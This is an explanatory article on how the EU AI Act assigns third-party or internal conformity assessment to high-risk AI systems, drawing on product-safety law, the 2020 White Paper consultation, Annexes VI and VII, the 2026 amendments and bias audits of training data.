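# Third-party conformity assessment of high-risk AI, and who audits training data for bias

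## What is third-party conformity assessment?

Conformity assessment is the process of showing that a product, system or organisation meets specified requirements. The requirements may come from a law, contract or technical standard, and the evidence may come from laboratory tests, document reviews or factory visits. In third-party assessment, a body independent of both the maker and the buyer does the checking. The European Union's AI Act applies third-party assessment to some AI systems, and takes most of its vocabulary from the regulation of physical goods.

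The maker of a battery-powered toy car can have its own engineers drop the car, pull at its wheels and measure how hot the battery gets, which is first-party assessment. A supermarket chain that plans to order 50,000 of the cars can test samples before it accepts delivery, which is second-party assessment. A laboratory with no stake in the sale can run the same tests, which is third-party assessment. The tests may be identical, but the testers differ in what they know and in what they stand to lose from a bad result. The maker usually knows the most, and the European Union's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008), the template for EU product laws, gives that knowledge as the reason for leaving the legal duty of conformity assessment with the manufacturer, even where an outside body takes part.

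The template sets strict rules for independence. The assessing body and its staff may not design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the products they assess, and they may not sell consultancy that conflicts with their judgement. Their pay may not depend on the number of assessments they carry out or on the results. A body that belongs to a trade association can still qualify if it demonstrates its independence. However, the maker chooses the body and signs a contract with it. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) notes that scholars have criticised this arrangement for AI.

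### From the law to the shop shelf

The EU regulates many manufactured goods through the New Legislative Framework, a common set of rules dating from 2008. ICAEW's *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022) lists machinery, gas appliances, medical equipment, toys, pressure equipment and drones among these goods. The Blue Guide is the European Commission's handbook to the framework. It is not binding, but lawyers and companies rely on it to interpret the rules.

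Lawmakers first write essential requirements, which state the result a product must achieve but not how to achieve it. For example, a toy law can require that parts a small child might swallow stay attached, without specifying how much force a wheel must withstand.

European standards bodies then write harmonised standards, at the Commission's request, that set out the technical details. Once the EU's Official Journal publishes the reference to a standard, a product that follows it has a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. A maker may prove compliance another way, but must then describe its solution in the technical documentation. If a member state or the Commission thinks a standard falls short of the law, it can object, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the reference. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims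 to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that a standard takes six years on average, which the Commission proposed in October 2026 to cut to four. The proposal would also clarify the use of "common specifications", a fallback for when full standards are not ready.

The maker then assembles technical documentation, including drawings, a risk analysis, test reports and a list of the standards it applied. Depending on the product, the maker either completes the assessment alone or brings in a notified body, which is an assessment body that a member state has designated for this work and reported to the Commission. Jacobs and colleagues explain that for some toys, a maker who applies the harmonised standards does the assessment without an outside body. Whether a notified body examines the toy car before it goes on sale can therefore depend on whether a harmonised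 standard for it exists yet.

If the product passes, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2008), only the manufacturer or its authorised representative may affix the marking, and by doing so the manufacturer takes responsibility for the product's compliance. The marking alone does not prove that a third party assessed the product. An identification number after the letters means that a notified body took part in controlling production, but no number appears if the body examined only the design.

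Public authorities usually get involved after a product has reached the market. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) requires each member state to designate market surveillance authorities, which check documents and, where appropriate, test samples in a laboratory. They cannot test everything, so they choose by risk, considering known hazards, a company's past record and consumer complaints. They must take "due account" of certificates from accredited bodies but do not have to accept them. If the toy car fails, the authority can require the maker to fix it, withdraw it from the supply chain or recall it from buyers. If the maker does too little, the authority can prohibit sales in its own country. It can also act against a product that meets every requirement but is still dangerous.

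These rules may soon change. The Commission put a revision of the framework on its 2026 work programme, and *Towards the EU Product Act*, by the consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the resulting law should strengthen market surveillance because unsafe goods keep arriving through online marketplaces outside the EU.

### Who supervises the assessors

A certificate is worth little if the body that issued it is incompetent or beholden to its client. The EU addresses this through accreditation, designation and notification, which people often confuse.

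Accreditation is a finding that a laboratory or certifier is competent to carry out a specific activity. Each member state appoints a single national accreditation body, which works on a non-profit basis and exercises public authority. It evaluates applicants against the EN ISO/IEC 17000 series of international standards, which has separate documents for testing laboratories, inspection bodies, product certifiers and management system certifiers. If an applicant is competent, the accreditation body issues a certificate and keeps monitoring the holder. The accreditation body may not offer assessment services itself or own shares in the companies it accredits. Its government monitors it, and accreditation bodies from other countries evaluate it.

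Accreditation alone does not give a laboratory a role under a product law. To act as a notified body, it must apply to the notifying authority, the national authority that assesses, designates and monitors notified bodies. The application names the products and procedures for which the laboratory claims competence. If the authority approves, it authorises the laboratory for those tasks (designation) and reports the decision to the Commission and the other member states (notification). They then have two weeks to object if an accreditation certificate supports the notification, and two months if none does. The laboratory may act as a notified body only after that period has passed without objection. Accreditation is the preferred proof of competence, but a notified body does not need it if the member state verifies its competence by other means and sends the evidence to the Commission.

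After a body has been notified, the notifying authority can still restrict, suspend or withdraw the notification. The Commission investigates doubts about a body's competence and can ask the member state to remove it. A notified body must refuse a certificate to a product that fails, and it can suspend or withdraw a certificate later. It must also tell other notified bodies in the same field about its refusals, and a maker who applies for an examination must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application elsewhere. These last two rules make it harder for makers to shop around for a lenient assessor.

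### Checking the product or checking the procedures

The European Union's Decision contains eight standard procedures, called modules and lettered A to H. The module determines whether an outside body takes part and how much it examines. Lawmakers choose among the modules for each type of product, and are supposed to match the procedure to the risk and avoid disproportionate burdens.

| Module | What happens |
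|---|---|
| A. Internal production control | The maker checks design and production alone and declares conformity. |
| B. Type examination | A notified body examines the design, through documents, specimens or both. |
| C. Conformity to type | The maker declares that its production matches the type approved under B. |
| D. Production quality assurance | After B, a notified body approves and monitors the maker's quality system for production and final testing. |
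| E. Product quality assurance | After B, a notified body approves and monitors the quality system for final inspection and testing only. |
| F. Product verification | After B, a notified body verifies the finished products, one by one or by statistical sampling. |
| G. Unit verification | A notified body verifies the design and the finished item together. |
| H. Full quality assurance | A notified body approves and monitors the quality system from design to final testing. |

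Some modules have variants. A1 and A2, for example, add product tests to the maker's own control. The maker may give these tests to a notified body or to an accredited in-house body, which is a separate unit of the company that takes no part in design or production.

Under modules B, F and G, the assessor examines the product. Under B, the notified body might take a specimen of the toy car, compare it with the drawings and test it. The notified body then certifies the design, and under module C the maker vouches for every car made to that design.

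In modules D, E and H, the assessment body assesses the maker's quality management system, meaning its documented procedures for designing, testing, monitoring and correcting its products. Under H, an audit team visits the premises and reviews the technical documentation to check that the company can identify the requirements that apply and run the right tests. At least one team member must have experience of the technology. The body returns for periodic audits and may make unannounced visits and test products. Module H does not require it to examine the product's design, but a variant, H1, does.

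Testing a specimen provides evidence only about that design at that time. Auditing procedures provides evidence that the company has a way of catching faults, but a company with excellent paperwork can still ship a bad product. These limits are tolerable for toys and boilers, because a design that passes a test behaves much the same six months later.

### What changes when a product learns from data

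An assessor can trace a toy car's behaviour to its drawings and materials. Developers of a machine-learning system specify much less of its behaviour directly. They adjust a model, the mathematical core of the system, until its outputs fit a large set of examples, so the system's behaviour depends heavily on the choice of examples.

Suppose a company builds a program to screen job applications and has 10,000 old applications, each labelled with the recruiter's decision. It might use 7,000 as training data, to fit the model, and 1,500 as validation data, to compare versions of the model and adjust its settings. It would hold back the last 1,500 as test data, to measure the finished model. If test applications leak into the training data, the model can score well because it was fitted to their labels, and the score is no longer a reliable measure of how it handles new applications.

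"Bias" can mean a systematic difference in how a system treats or serves groups of people, such as when the screening program rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men. It can also mean a flaw in the data that can cause such a difference, such as when only 500 of the 10,000 old applications came from women, or when the labels record the decisions of recruiters who preferred men. A data audit checks for such flaws by examining the data sets, including their origin, composition and labels. An outcome audit checks for unequal treatment by comparing the system's outputs or errors across groups.

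A system's learned behaviour can also change after it has been assessed. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act*, describes a certified system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease brings in many more older patients than the developers had planned for. For about a month, the provider retrains the model overnight on new hospital data and adds constraints to reduce disparities between age groups. The hospital's engineers also make changes outside the provider's direct oversight. Accuracy holds steady, and the provider insists that the system is the same one. Many of the clinicians disagree and want a full reassessment, but the provider has meanwhile licensed the system to twelve institutions. The case is an illustration, not evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that accuracy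 can hold steady while the way a system works changes greatly.

Under EU product law, a "substantially modified" product can count as new and need a fresh assessment, depending on whether its original performance, purpose or type has changed, according to Cooley's *The new blue EU updates key Blue Guide to products laws* (2022). This test is workable for a rebuilt machine but much harder to apply to software that its provider retrains every night, because no single update may look substantial.

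Even a system that nobody updates can be hard to judge from one inspection. A model may accept a huge variety of inputs, and engineers often cannot explain why it gives a particular output, so good results on the cases an assessor tried may not hold for others. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that examining only the product is "inconclusive" for systems that keep learning or whose workings are opaque. They think the assessor must also examine how the organisation handles unexpected behaviour, and must keep monitoring the system while it is in use. They are equally critical of auditing the procedures without ever testing the system. All four work for Germany's national accreditation body, which has a professional interest in thorough assessment, and their case rests more on reasoning about the technology than on a record of failed inspections. Their reasoning still seems sound. It supports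 an approach close to module H1, which combines an audit of procedures, an examination of the design and repeat visits. The AI Act's own procedure for outside assessment largely follows that module.

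## Why did regulators want high-risk AI inspected before deployment?

The EU's plan to check AI before it goes on sale dates from 19 February 2020, when the European Commission published its *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a consultation document on regulating the technology. The paper was not binding, but it contains early versions of much that later became law. The Commission proposed a category of high-risk applications, requirements for their training data, and a "prior conformity assessment" that a system would have to pass before reaching the market.

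### The plan of 2020

The Commission proposed inspecting only high-risk AI. An application would normally count as high-risk only if both its sector and its use were risky. The law would list the sectors, and the Commission suggested healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector. The use also had to be likely to create significant risks, such as injury, death or a legal effect on someone's rights. For example, software that schedules hospital appointments operates in a risky sector, but the Commission thought a flaw in it would not normally justify legislation.

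Some uses would have counted as high-risk in every sector. These included recruitment and other uses that affect workers' rights, so a program that screens job applications would have qualified whether a hospital or a shoe shop used it. They also included remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features.

Developers of high-risk applications would have to train them on data that covers all the scenarios that matter for safety. For a self-driving car, that might include snow, darkness and a child running out between parked vehicles. To prevent illegal discrimination, the data would also have to be "sufficiently representative", particularly of gender and ethnicity. Developers would keep records of how they selected the data, and in some cases keep the data itself, so that an authority could trace a bad decision to its source.

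The prior assessment could include testing, inspection or certification, and the assessor could check both the algorithms and the data sets. If a system failed the assessment because of its training data, the developer would have to correct the fault, "for instance by re-training the system in the EU". Foreign developers would face the same assessment as European ones. Retraining is a more drastic remedy than replacing a part in a physical product, because it can change behaviour unrelated to the original fault, and someone then has to test the system again.

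The Commission suggested that notified bodies could carry out these assessments, since independence would increase trust and objectivity. But it acknowledged that an assessor cannot easily verify in advance that a company will inform its users properly, and that a system that keeps learning may need several assessments over its lifetime. National authorities would therefore continue to monitor systems after they went on sale.

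### How cars and surgery became the standard examples

The self-driving car example comes from the Commission's White Paper, which describes a car that misidentifies an object on the road and causes an accident. The paper uses self-driving cars again to show how hard it can be for a victim to prove what went wrong. Its chapter on regulation does not mention surgery; the closest reference is a footnote about AI systems that perform medical tasks directly on a patient.

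Journalists and lobbyists made the example more specific. Wallace (2020), reporting for *Science* on the day of publication, mentioned "a medical device" alongside the self-driving car. About a week later, Innovation Origins' *Law in the making* described medical equipment whose AI makes a wrong decision during surgery, and attributed the point to the White Paper. *AI, data, digital strategy*, a summary by the trade association Eurosmart, gave "surgery robots or autonomous cars" as examples of high-risk applications.

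The Commission also used surgery as an example when it announced its proposed AI law in April 2021. Its press release, *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021), describes AI in robot-assisted surgery as a high-risk safety component. The news site EUbusiness reprinted the release as *New EU legal framework for AI sets standards for trust*. In robot-assisted surgery, the surgeon usually controls the robot's instruments from the same room. The Commission's example does not depend on remote surgery, a narrower category in which the surgeon operates from somewhere else.

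Self-driving cars and surgical robots give a misleading idea of what the new law would change. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) would not have applied directly to cars, which have their own approval system. Lawmakers would only have had to take its requirements into account when they next wrote detailed vehicle rules. Even so, the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence* page lists autonomous driving among the high-risk systems that must meet strict requirements. Surgical robots already fell under medical device law. The Commission had to design a new regime mainly for more ordinary software, such as programs that sort CVs, score exams or rate borrowers.

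### The case for checking first

The simplest argument is that a court can award compensation for some harms, such as a death, but cannot undo them. The European Commission also argued that, although people are biased too, the same bias in a widely used program could affect far more people, "without the social control mechanisms that govern human behaviour". A biased recruiter, for example, affects only the candidates they assess.

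Defects in AI can also be hard to see. An applicant whom a program rejects can't compare the result with anyone else's. The employer who bought the program sees a ranking but may not know what produced it. The Commission cited research by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which found that facial analysis programs made few errors in determining the gender of lighter-skinned men but many with darker-skinned women. A customer who tried such a program on a few colleagues could easily miss the problem, while a systematic test before sale would be much more likely to find it.

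The remaining argument is that people injured by AI might struggle to win compensation. Under the product liability law in force in 2020, they had to prove that the product was defective and that the defect had caused damage. If a self-driving car hits a cyclist, much of the evidence is in software and data that the manufacturer controls, and the Commission feared that victims would not get access to it. If few victims can win, the threat of lawsuits gives manufacturers little reason to be careful. The Commission was also unsure whether EU product safety law covered stand-alone software outside a few sectors such as medicine.

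Some organisations doubted that AI had created a legal gap. DIGITALEUROPE (2020), a digital industry trade association, saw "little to no gaps" in safety and liability law and pointed out that the liability rules had remained workable through more than thirty years of new technology. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2020), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, doubted that the troublesome features were unique to AI. Some automated trains run without AI, and other kinds of large-scale data processing can be just as complex. It asked the Commission to show which gap in the law each risk exposed.

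No one had good figures on how often AI harmed people, partly because few mechanisms existed for recording it. The lack of figures is only weak evidence against inspection, because victims will make few complaints about defects they cannot see. But without those figures, the Commission could not estimate how much harm inspection would prevent.

Irreversible harm is the best reason to inspect cars and surgical robots, but regulators were already inspecting those. The stronger reason to inspect hiring and credit software is that the people affected cannot detect its defects themselves.

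### What the consultation brought in

The consultation ran until 14 June 2020. According to the European Commission, it drew 1,215 contributions, including 352 from companies and business associations, 406 from individuals and 160 from civil society groups. Respondents chose to take part, so the results show the views of interested parties, not of Europeans in general.

Industry's most obvious concern was cost. DIGITALEUROPE warned that small companies might be unable to afford "expensive, and repeated, assessments". It wanted any new assessment to be a self-assessment, limited to cases with a real risk of serious harm to health or safety, and to form part of existing procedures such as those for vehicles and medical devices. As an alternative to checking each product, it suggested voluntary certification of a company's development processes, which would let the company release new versions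 without reassessing each one. This would solve the problem of delay, but like any audit that checks only procedures, it would not examine the product itself.

Delaying deployment can also do harm. DIGITALEUROPE argued that a risk assessment should count the benefits of using AI and the drawbacks of not using it. If a program finds tumours that doctors miss, patients are worse off for every month that certification delays its use. The same reasoning applies to updates that fix a known fault. Delay seems to matter more for software than for toys, because software changes much more often.

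Assessors also had little to measure against. A rule that data must be "sufficiently representative" does not specify how many older women a data set needs. In discussing a voluntary quality label for low-risk AI, the EDPS observed that AI lacked standards developers could use to check their compliance consistently, and it thought the label would have limited value without them. A compulsory assessment faces the same problem. The EDPS also foresaw conflicting verdicts, because companies that plan risky uses of personal data must already carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people's rights. A system might pass one assessment and fail the other.

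The most fundamental objection was that an inspection could reassure people without making them safer. In *Submission to the European Commission on “White Paper on AI”*, written for the AI Now Institute at New York University, Kak, Richardson and Dobbe (2020) argued that AI systems rarely fail because of technical features alone. More often the cause is a poor safety culture, inadequate specifications or the way people and machines interact. For example, drivers who rely on automation can become complacent and lose their manual skills. An assessor who examined only the software would miss such problems.

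Kak and colleagues proposed algorithmic impact assessments in place of conformity assessments. A conformity assessor decides whether a system meets its requirements. In an impact assessment, the organisation that plans to use the system consults the people it would affect about whether to use it at all. The assessment would come before deployment, and stopping the project would have to be a real option. Kak and colleagues also wanted outside researchers and auditors to have continuing access to systems, in some cases including the training data or records of past decisions.

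The EDPS also wanted to go further than the Commission. It considered the definition of high risk too narrow and recommended an impact assessment for every planned deployment of AI, with at least the main findings published where possible. It wanted some safeguards to apply to all AI and some uses to be forbidden from the outset. *Input on the European Commission White Paper "On Artificial Intelligence"* (2020), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, recommended regularly certifying new technologies and their data sets before development and deployment could proceed.

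The critics of the plan disagreed with one another at least as much as with the Commission. Industry objected to the burden of inspection, while the EDPS and AI Now thought the Commission would inspect too few systems or too little of each one.

The questionnaire results do not settle whether third-party assessment or self-assessment had more support. About 62% of respondents favoured combining checks before sale with surveillance afterwards, and only 3% wanted surveillance alone. About 28% supported third-party assessment of high-risk applications, compared with 21% for self-assessment. In the 2021 proposal, the European Commission reported that more than half of those with a view on enforcement, especially business associations, favoured self-assessment beforehand combined with enforcement afterwards. That wording makes self-assessment look more popular than it was in the questionnaire,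 where the 62% endorsed a combination without saying who should do the first check.

### Why the 2021 proposal relied on internal control

On 21 April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, which dropped the sector-and-use test. An AI system would be high-risk if it was a safety component of a product that already needed third-party assessment, or if its purpose appeared on a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring.

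Under the Commission's proposal, the body that assessed a product would at the same time assess whether its AI safety components met the AI requirements. Providers of stand-alone systems on the list would check their own systems, a procedure called internal control. The exception was remote biometric identification, which would require third-party assessment.

The European Commission argued that regulation of AI was at an early stage, the industry was changing quickly, and "expertise for auditing is only now being accumulated". It also wanted to limit the burden on companies and notified bodies, which would need time to build capacity. For products, it wanted to keep the procedures manufacturers already knew.

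Internal control was meant to be more than a formality. The provider would have to document its compliance with every requirement, run quality and risk management systems, monitor the system after sale and register it in a public EU database. A substantial modification would require a new assessment unless the provider had planned and documented the change in advance, an exception that partly addressed the objection about delay. Market surveillance authorities could investigate once the system was on the market.

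The proposal was based on an impact assessment, the Commission's study of the likely effects of its policy options. An internal review board gave the first version a negative opinion after a meeting in December 2020 and approved a revised version in March 2021. The study estimated the following costs for an average high-risk system.

| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Developing the system | about €170,000 |
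| Meeting the requirements | €6,000–7,000 |
| Verifying that the system meets them | €3,000–7,500 |
| Human oversight, paid by the user | €5,000–8,000 a year |

On these figures, compliance would add about 4% to the cost of development, and verification another 2 to 4%. If that is right, cost alone is a weak reason to avoid outside assessment. But the verification estimate assumed that a notified body would spend one to two and a half days reviewing a system's documentation, with any audit of the provider's quality management system charged separately. Two days is hardly enough to read the documentation for a complex system, let alone examine a large data set or run new tests. A thorough inspection would cost more, and the cheaper one could be criticized for giving false assurance.

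### The critics' reply

*The European Union's AI Act*, a scholarly chapter on the law, describes a shift in European policy from relying on voluntary ethics codes towards binding rules. Internal control fits that shift only in part, because the provider bound by the requirements also judges whether it has met them.

AI Now criticised self-assessment a year before the AI Act was proposed. Kak and colleagues cited complaints from digital rights groups that EU data protection law had opened significant loopholes by letting organisations assess their own risks. Those organisations decided how risky their own activities were, whereas under the AI Act proposal the law would classify a system as high-risk and the provider would check that it complied. Both arrangements create much the same conflict of interest, though, because the company making the assessment benefits if it is lenient.

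The Commission's answer was strong enforcement after sale, but its own White Paper had earlier warned that surveillance authorities might lack the technical ability to inspect AI systems. The EDPS shared the concern and noted that most data protection authorities already considered their staff, money and technical resources insufficient. The Commission estimated that each member state might need between 1 and 25 full-time posts for the new supervisory work, depending on what it already had.

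The shortage of auditors is a better argument, since an incompetent assessor could do more harm than having none by certifying a system they didn't understand. But it is an argument for waiting, and the wait could be long because companies have little reason to train AI auditors until the law creates demand for them.

The Commission had expected a large set of harmonised standards to be ready within three or four years. In an amending text five years later, the Council of the EU (2026) cited delays in preparing them. According to the Council's *Timeline*, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI embedded in products from 2 August 2028.

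## Which high-risk AI systems must an outside body assess, and what does it examine?

The AI Act requires an outside body to assess some biometric systems, which recognise or classify people by their faces, voices or other bodily features. It also requires an outside assessment of AI in certain products that already need one, including many medical devices. Most uses on the Act's high-risk list need no outside assessment. A company that sells software for screening job applicants, scoring borrowers or marking exams checks its own product.

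The rules are in Article 43 of the Act, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote part of that article in July 2026. The table below follows the amended text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up edition of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Annex VI is the procedure for internal control, and Annex VII is the procedure for outside assessment.

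| Type of system | Procedure | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric, standards or common specifications fully applied | Annex VI or VII, as the provider prefers | The provider or an outside body |
| Biometric, standards missing or only partly applied | Annex VII | A notified body |
| The same, for police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions | Annex VII | The market surveillance authority |
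| The same, under the supervision of the Commission's AI Office | Annex VII | A notified body acting for the Commission |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring, credit and education | Annex VI | The provider |
| AI in regulated products, such as toys, lifts and medical devices | The product law's procedure, plus most of the Annex VII checks | Usually a notified body |
| AI in machinery, vehicles and aircraft | The sector's own rules | Depends on the sector |

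### Biometric systems

The biometric part of the list covers remote identification, categorisation of people by sensitive attributes, and emotion recognition, which infers people's feelings or intentions. A gate that only confirms that a traveller matches their passport does not count as remote identification.

A provider of one of these systems may use internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's common specifications, for the Act's requirements. Those requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. If neither standards nor specifications exist, or the provider has followed only part of a standard, it must use the Annex VII procedure. If the EU has published a standard with a restriction, the provider needs that procedure only for the restricted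 part.

The outside check on biometrics is therefore partly temporary. Every provider needs it until a complete set of standards exists, after which providers that follow those standards will no longer need it. In July 2026, Jacobs and colleagues described the standards requested by the Commission as still pending. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, describes an October 2025 draft on quality management. That standard would not by itself allow internal control, because Article 43 refers to standards on matters such as data and accuracy, and the duty to run a quality management system is in a different part of the Act.

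A good standard would make self-assessment easier to verify, since an authority could later check whether the provider had followed the standard, but the provider would still have a conflict of interest.

### When a public authority takes over

Under Annex VII, a provider can normally choose any notified body. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, the market surveillance authority does the assessment instead. For EU institutions, that authority is the European Data Protection Supervisor. This removes the commercial tie between assessor and client, but the same authority must later supervise the system on the market, and it may be slow to find fault with something it approved. A provider that has fully applied the standards can avoid this assessment by choosing internal control, even if its customer is the police.

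The Commission has a similar role for systems that its AI Office supervises. Some of these are built on a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks, by the same company or corporate group that developed the model. Others are part of very large online platforms or search engines. If such a system needs a third-party assessment, the provider applies to the Commission, which must delegate the work to a notified body and can withdraw it immediately if the body does it badly. The provider still pays the body directly but apparently no longer chooses it, which should make it harder for providers to seek out a lenient assessor.

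Few systems are likely to take this route. The AI Office's remit over systems built on general-purpose models excludes regulated products, and most other listed uses need only internal control. That leaves mainly biometric systems, such as an emotion-recognition service that a model developer builds on its own model.

In exceptional cases, a market surveillance authority may allow a system to be used for a limited period before its assessment is finished. It may do so for reasons such as public security or the protection of life, if it concludes that the system meets the requirements. In an emergency, the police may start using a system first and request authorisation during or after its use. If the authority refuses, they must stop using the system at once and discard the results.

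### The rest of the list

The other seven groups on the list are critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Providers of these systems follow Annex VI, which does not involve a notified body. This division does not match the level of risk very closely. For example, a vendor assesses its own police software for estimating whether someone will reoffend, but may need outside approval for software that recognises faces.

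The Commission can move any of these uses to Annex VII without a new law by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control is working and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. If they lack capacity, hiring software could stay under internal control even if internal control works poorly.

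A provider can also conclude that its system is not high-risk, even though its use is on the list. Jacobs and colleagues explain that this exception covers systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task. The provider makes this judgement itself, but must document its reasoning and register the system in the EU database.

### How Annex VII works

Suppose a company develops a system that compares faces in a football crowd with a list of banned fans, and a stadium can legally use it. No complete set of standards exists, so a notified body must assess the system. The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the procedure.

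The company first applies for approval of its quality management system. It submits the documents describing that system, an explanation of how it will keep the system effective, and a list of the AI products the system covers, with the technical documentation for each. The body decides whether the company's procedures meet the Act's requirements and gives its reasons. In this case it might check who approves a new version of the AI product for release and what happens when a steward reports that the product has picked out the wrong person.

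The company makes a second application for the face-recognition system. The notified body mainly examines the technical documentation. This must cover the system's purpose, its design, the data behind it, what it optimises for and how people will oversee it. It must also include signed and dated test reports, and accuracy figures for the specific groups of people on whom the stadium will use the system. Smaller companies may supply this information on a simplified form, which the notified body must accept. The body can also access the data sets where its task requires it.

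If the notified body accepts the company's test reports, it can approve the system without running its own tests. It can also ask the company for more evidence or more testing. If the company had tested the cameras only in daylight, for example, the body could demand results from evening matches in the rain. If the company's tests do not satisfy the body, it must carry out suitable tests itself.

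The body can examine the trained model, including its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), only if it needs to, has exhausted all other reasonable means and makes a reasoned request. Laws on trade secrets and intellectual property still apply. An assessor can measure errors without seeing the parameters, by submitting test photographs and counting the mistakes. The restriction matters more if the assessor wants to know why the mistakes happen.

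If the system passes, the body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate", though it may have examined little besides documentation. A certificate lasts up to four years for a biometric system and up to five for AI in a regulated product, and renewing it requires a reassessment. If the system fails, the body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons, and the company can appeal. If the training data caused the failure, the company must retrain the system before applying again. Jacobs and colleagues add that passing an assessment does not protect a company from product liability claims.

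After approval, the notified body audits the company periodically to check that it follows its own procedures. The company must let the auditors into the places where it designs, develops and tests its systems, and the auditors may run further tests. Annex VII sets no interval between audits. It also gives auditors no right to visit the stadium, so they depend largely on what the company has learned from its customers. The company's quality management system must include a way to collect that information.

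The company must also tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance or the system's purpose. The body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Every high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that the initial assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, the Act kept the 2021 proposal's exception for changes planned and documented in advance. The stadium company could use this exception for monthly retraining, with limits on how far performance may shift. It could not use it to add a feature that detects angry fans, because that would change the system's purpose.

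Jacobs and colleagues think Annex VII largely meets their criteria for assessing AI. That seems right about its structure, but the notified body mostly decides how deep the assessment goes, and Annex VII sets no minimum number of tests or days. VDE, a German engineering association that also tests and certifies products, says a forthcoming standard, prEN 18285, will specify the phases of an assessment and the types of evidence required. Until assessors share a method, two competent notified bodies could examine the same system quite differently.

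### The hiring tool by comparison

The program described earlier that screens job applications must meet the same requirements, including those on data, accuracy and oversight, but its provider follows Annex VI. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act. It then examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the program meets the requirements, and checks that the documentation matches how it develops and monitors the program. If satisfied, the provider signs the declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and registers the program.

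The provider has no certificate to renew after four years, and nobody outside the company routinely audits its procedures. When the provider changes the program, it decides for itself whether the change is substantial and, if so, repeats its own assessment. If the program runs on the provider's own general-purpose model, the AI Office, rather than a national authority, may supervise it, but the provider still assesses it internally before sale.

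An outsider examines the hiring tool only if an authority decides to investigate. The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* explains that these authorities can demand documentation, data sets and source code, which gives them at least as much access as a notified body has. It also calls complaints from individuals essential to enforcement, but complaints are a weak trigger for investigating hiring software because rejected applicants can see so little of how it works.

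### AI inside regulated products

Article 43 covers AI in products regulated by eleven EU laws, on goods such as toys, lifts, gas appliances and medical devices. As in the 2021 proposal, this AI is high-risk only if the product law requires a third-party assessment. Under the 2026 amendments, AI used only for convenience, better performance or quality control unrelated to safety is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A third-party assessment that concerns only radio interference, not health or safety, does not make a product's AI high-risk.

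The provider follows the procedure in the product law. Makers of mass-produced gas appliances, for example, must have a notified body examine the design, but can then choose between checks on finished products and audits of their production or final testing. Jacobs and colleagues mapped the procedures available for each category of product and found all eight standard modules in use. Module H1, the closest to Annex VII, was available only for lifts and cableways.

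This variety left a gap in the original Act. For example, the maker of a boiler that uses AI to detect dangerous flames could choose a design examination followed by product checks. The notified body would examine the AI's technical documentation, but no outsider had to audit how the company developed and monitored the AI. Jacobs and colleagues criticise this kind of product-only assessment.

The Commission's draft amendment would have required the missing audit, but it also deleted the rule that applied Annex VII's checks on technical documentation. Jacobs and colleagues warned that a notified body could then have approved the company's procedures under module H, which covers only quality assurance, without examining the AI.

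The final text avoids both problems. Under the European Union's amended Article 43(3), the assessment must cover the quality management system and the technical documentation, whichever module the maker chooses. The rules on data access, further tests, model access and periodic audits also apply. The boiler maker is therefore subject to most of Annex VII as well as the checks on the boiler. The Annex VII procedure for the notified body to decide whether a change needs a new assessment or a supplement does not carry over, but the general rule on substantial modifications still applies.

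Makers of some products, such as certain toys, can follow harmonised standards instead of using a notified body. They keep this option when the product has a high-risk AI component, but only if they have also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. Jacobs and colleagues noted that, read literally, the original Act might not have treated such a toy as high-risk, since its maker could lawfully avoid third-party assessment. They argued that this reading would make the condition about AI standards pointless. The amended text supports them, because it states that high-risk classification does not take away the maker's choice of procedure.

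The amendment applies checks written for a notified body to all high-risk AI in these products, but it also lets some makers proceed without one. Presumably those makers carry out the checks themselves.

If a system falls under both a product law and the list of sensitive uses, the product law's procedure takes priority. For example, software that sorts emergency patients is on the list and would normally need only internal control. But if it is also a medical device that requires a notified body, that body must assess it.

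### Gaps that the amendment left open

The most serious remaining gap that Jacobs and colleagues identify is in the rules for custom-made medical devices. EU law exempts these devices from third-party assessment, even when it places them in a high-risk class, unless they are implants in the highest class. The AI Act's classification depends on whether the product law requires an outside assessment, so AI in an exempt device does not count as high-risk. The Act's requirements on data, accuracy and oversight therefore don't apply to it either. Their example is custom-made software that informs treatment decisions which could cause death. They think the exemption was probably unintended, and the 2026 amendment does not address it. They do not estimate how many such systems exist, so it is hard to say how much harm the gap could do.

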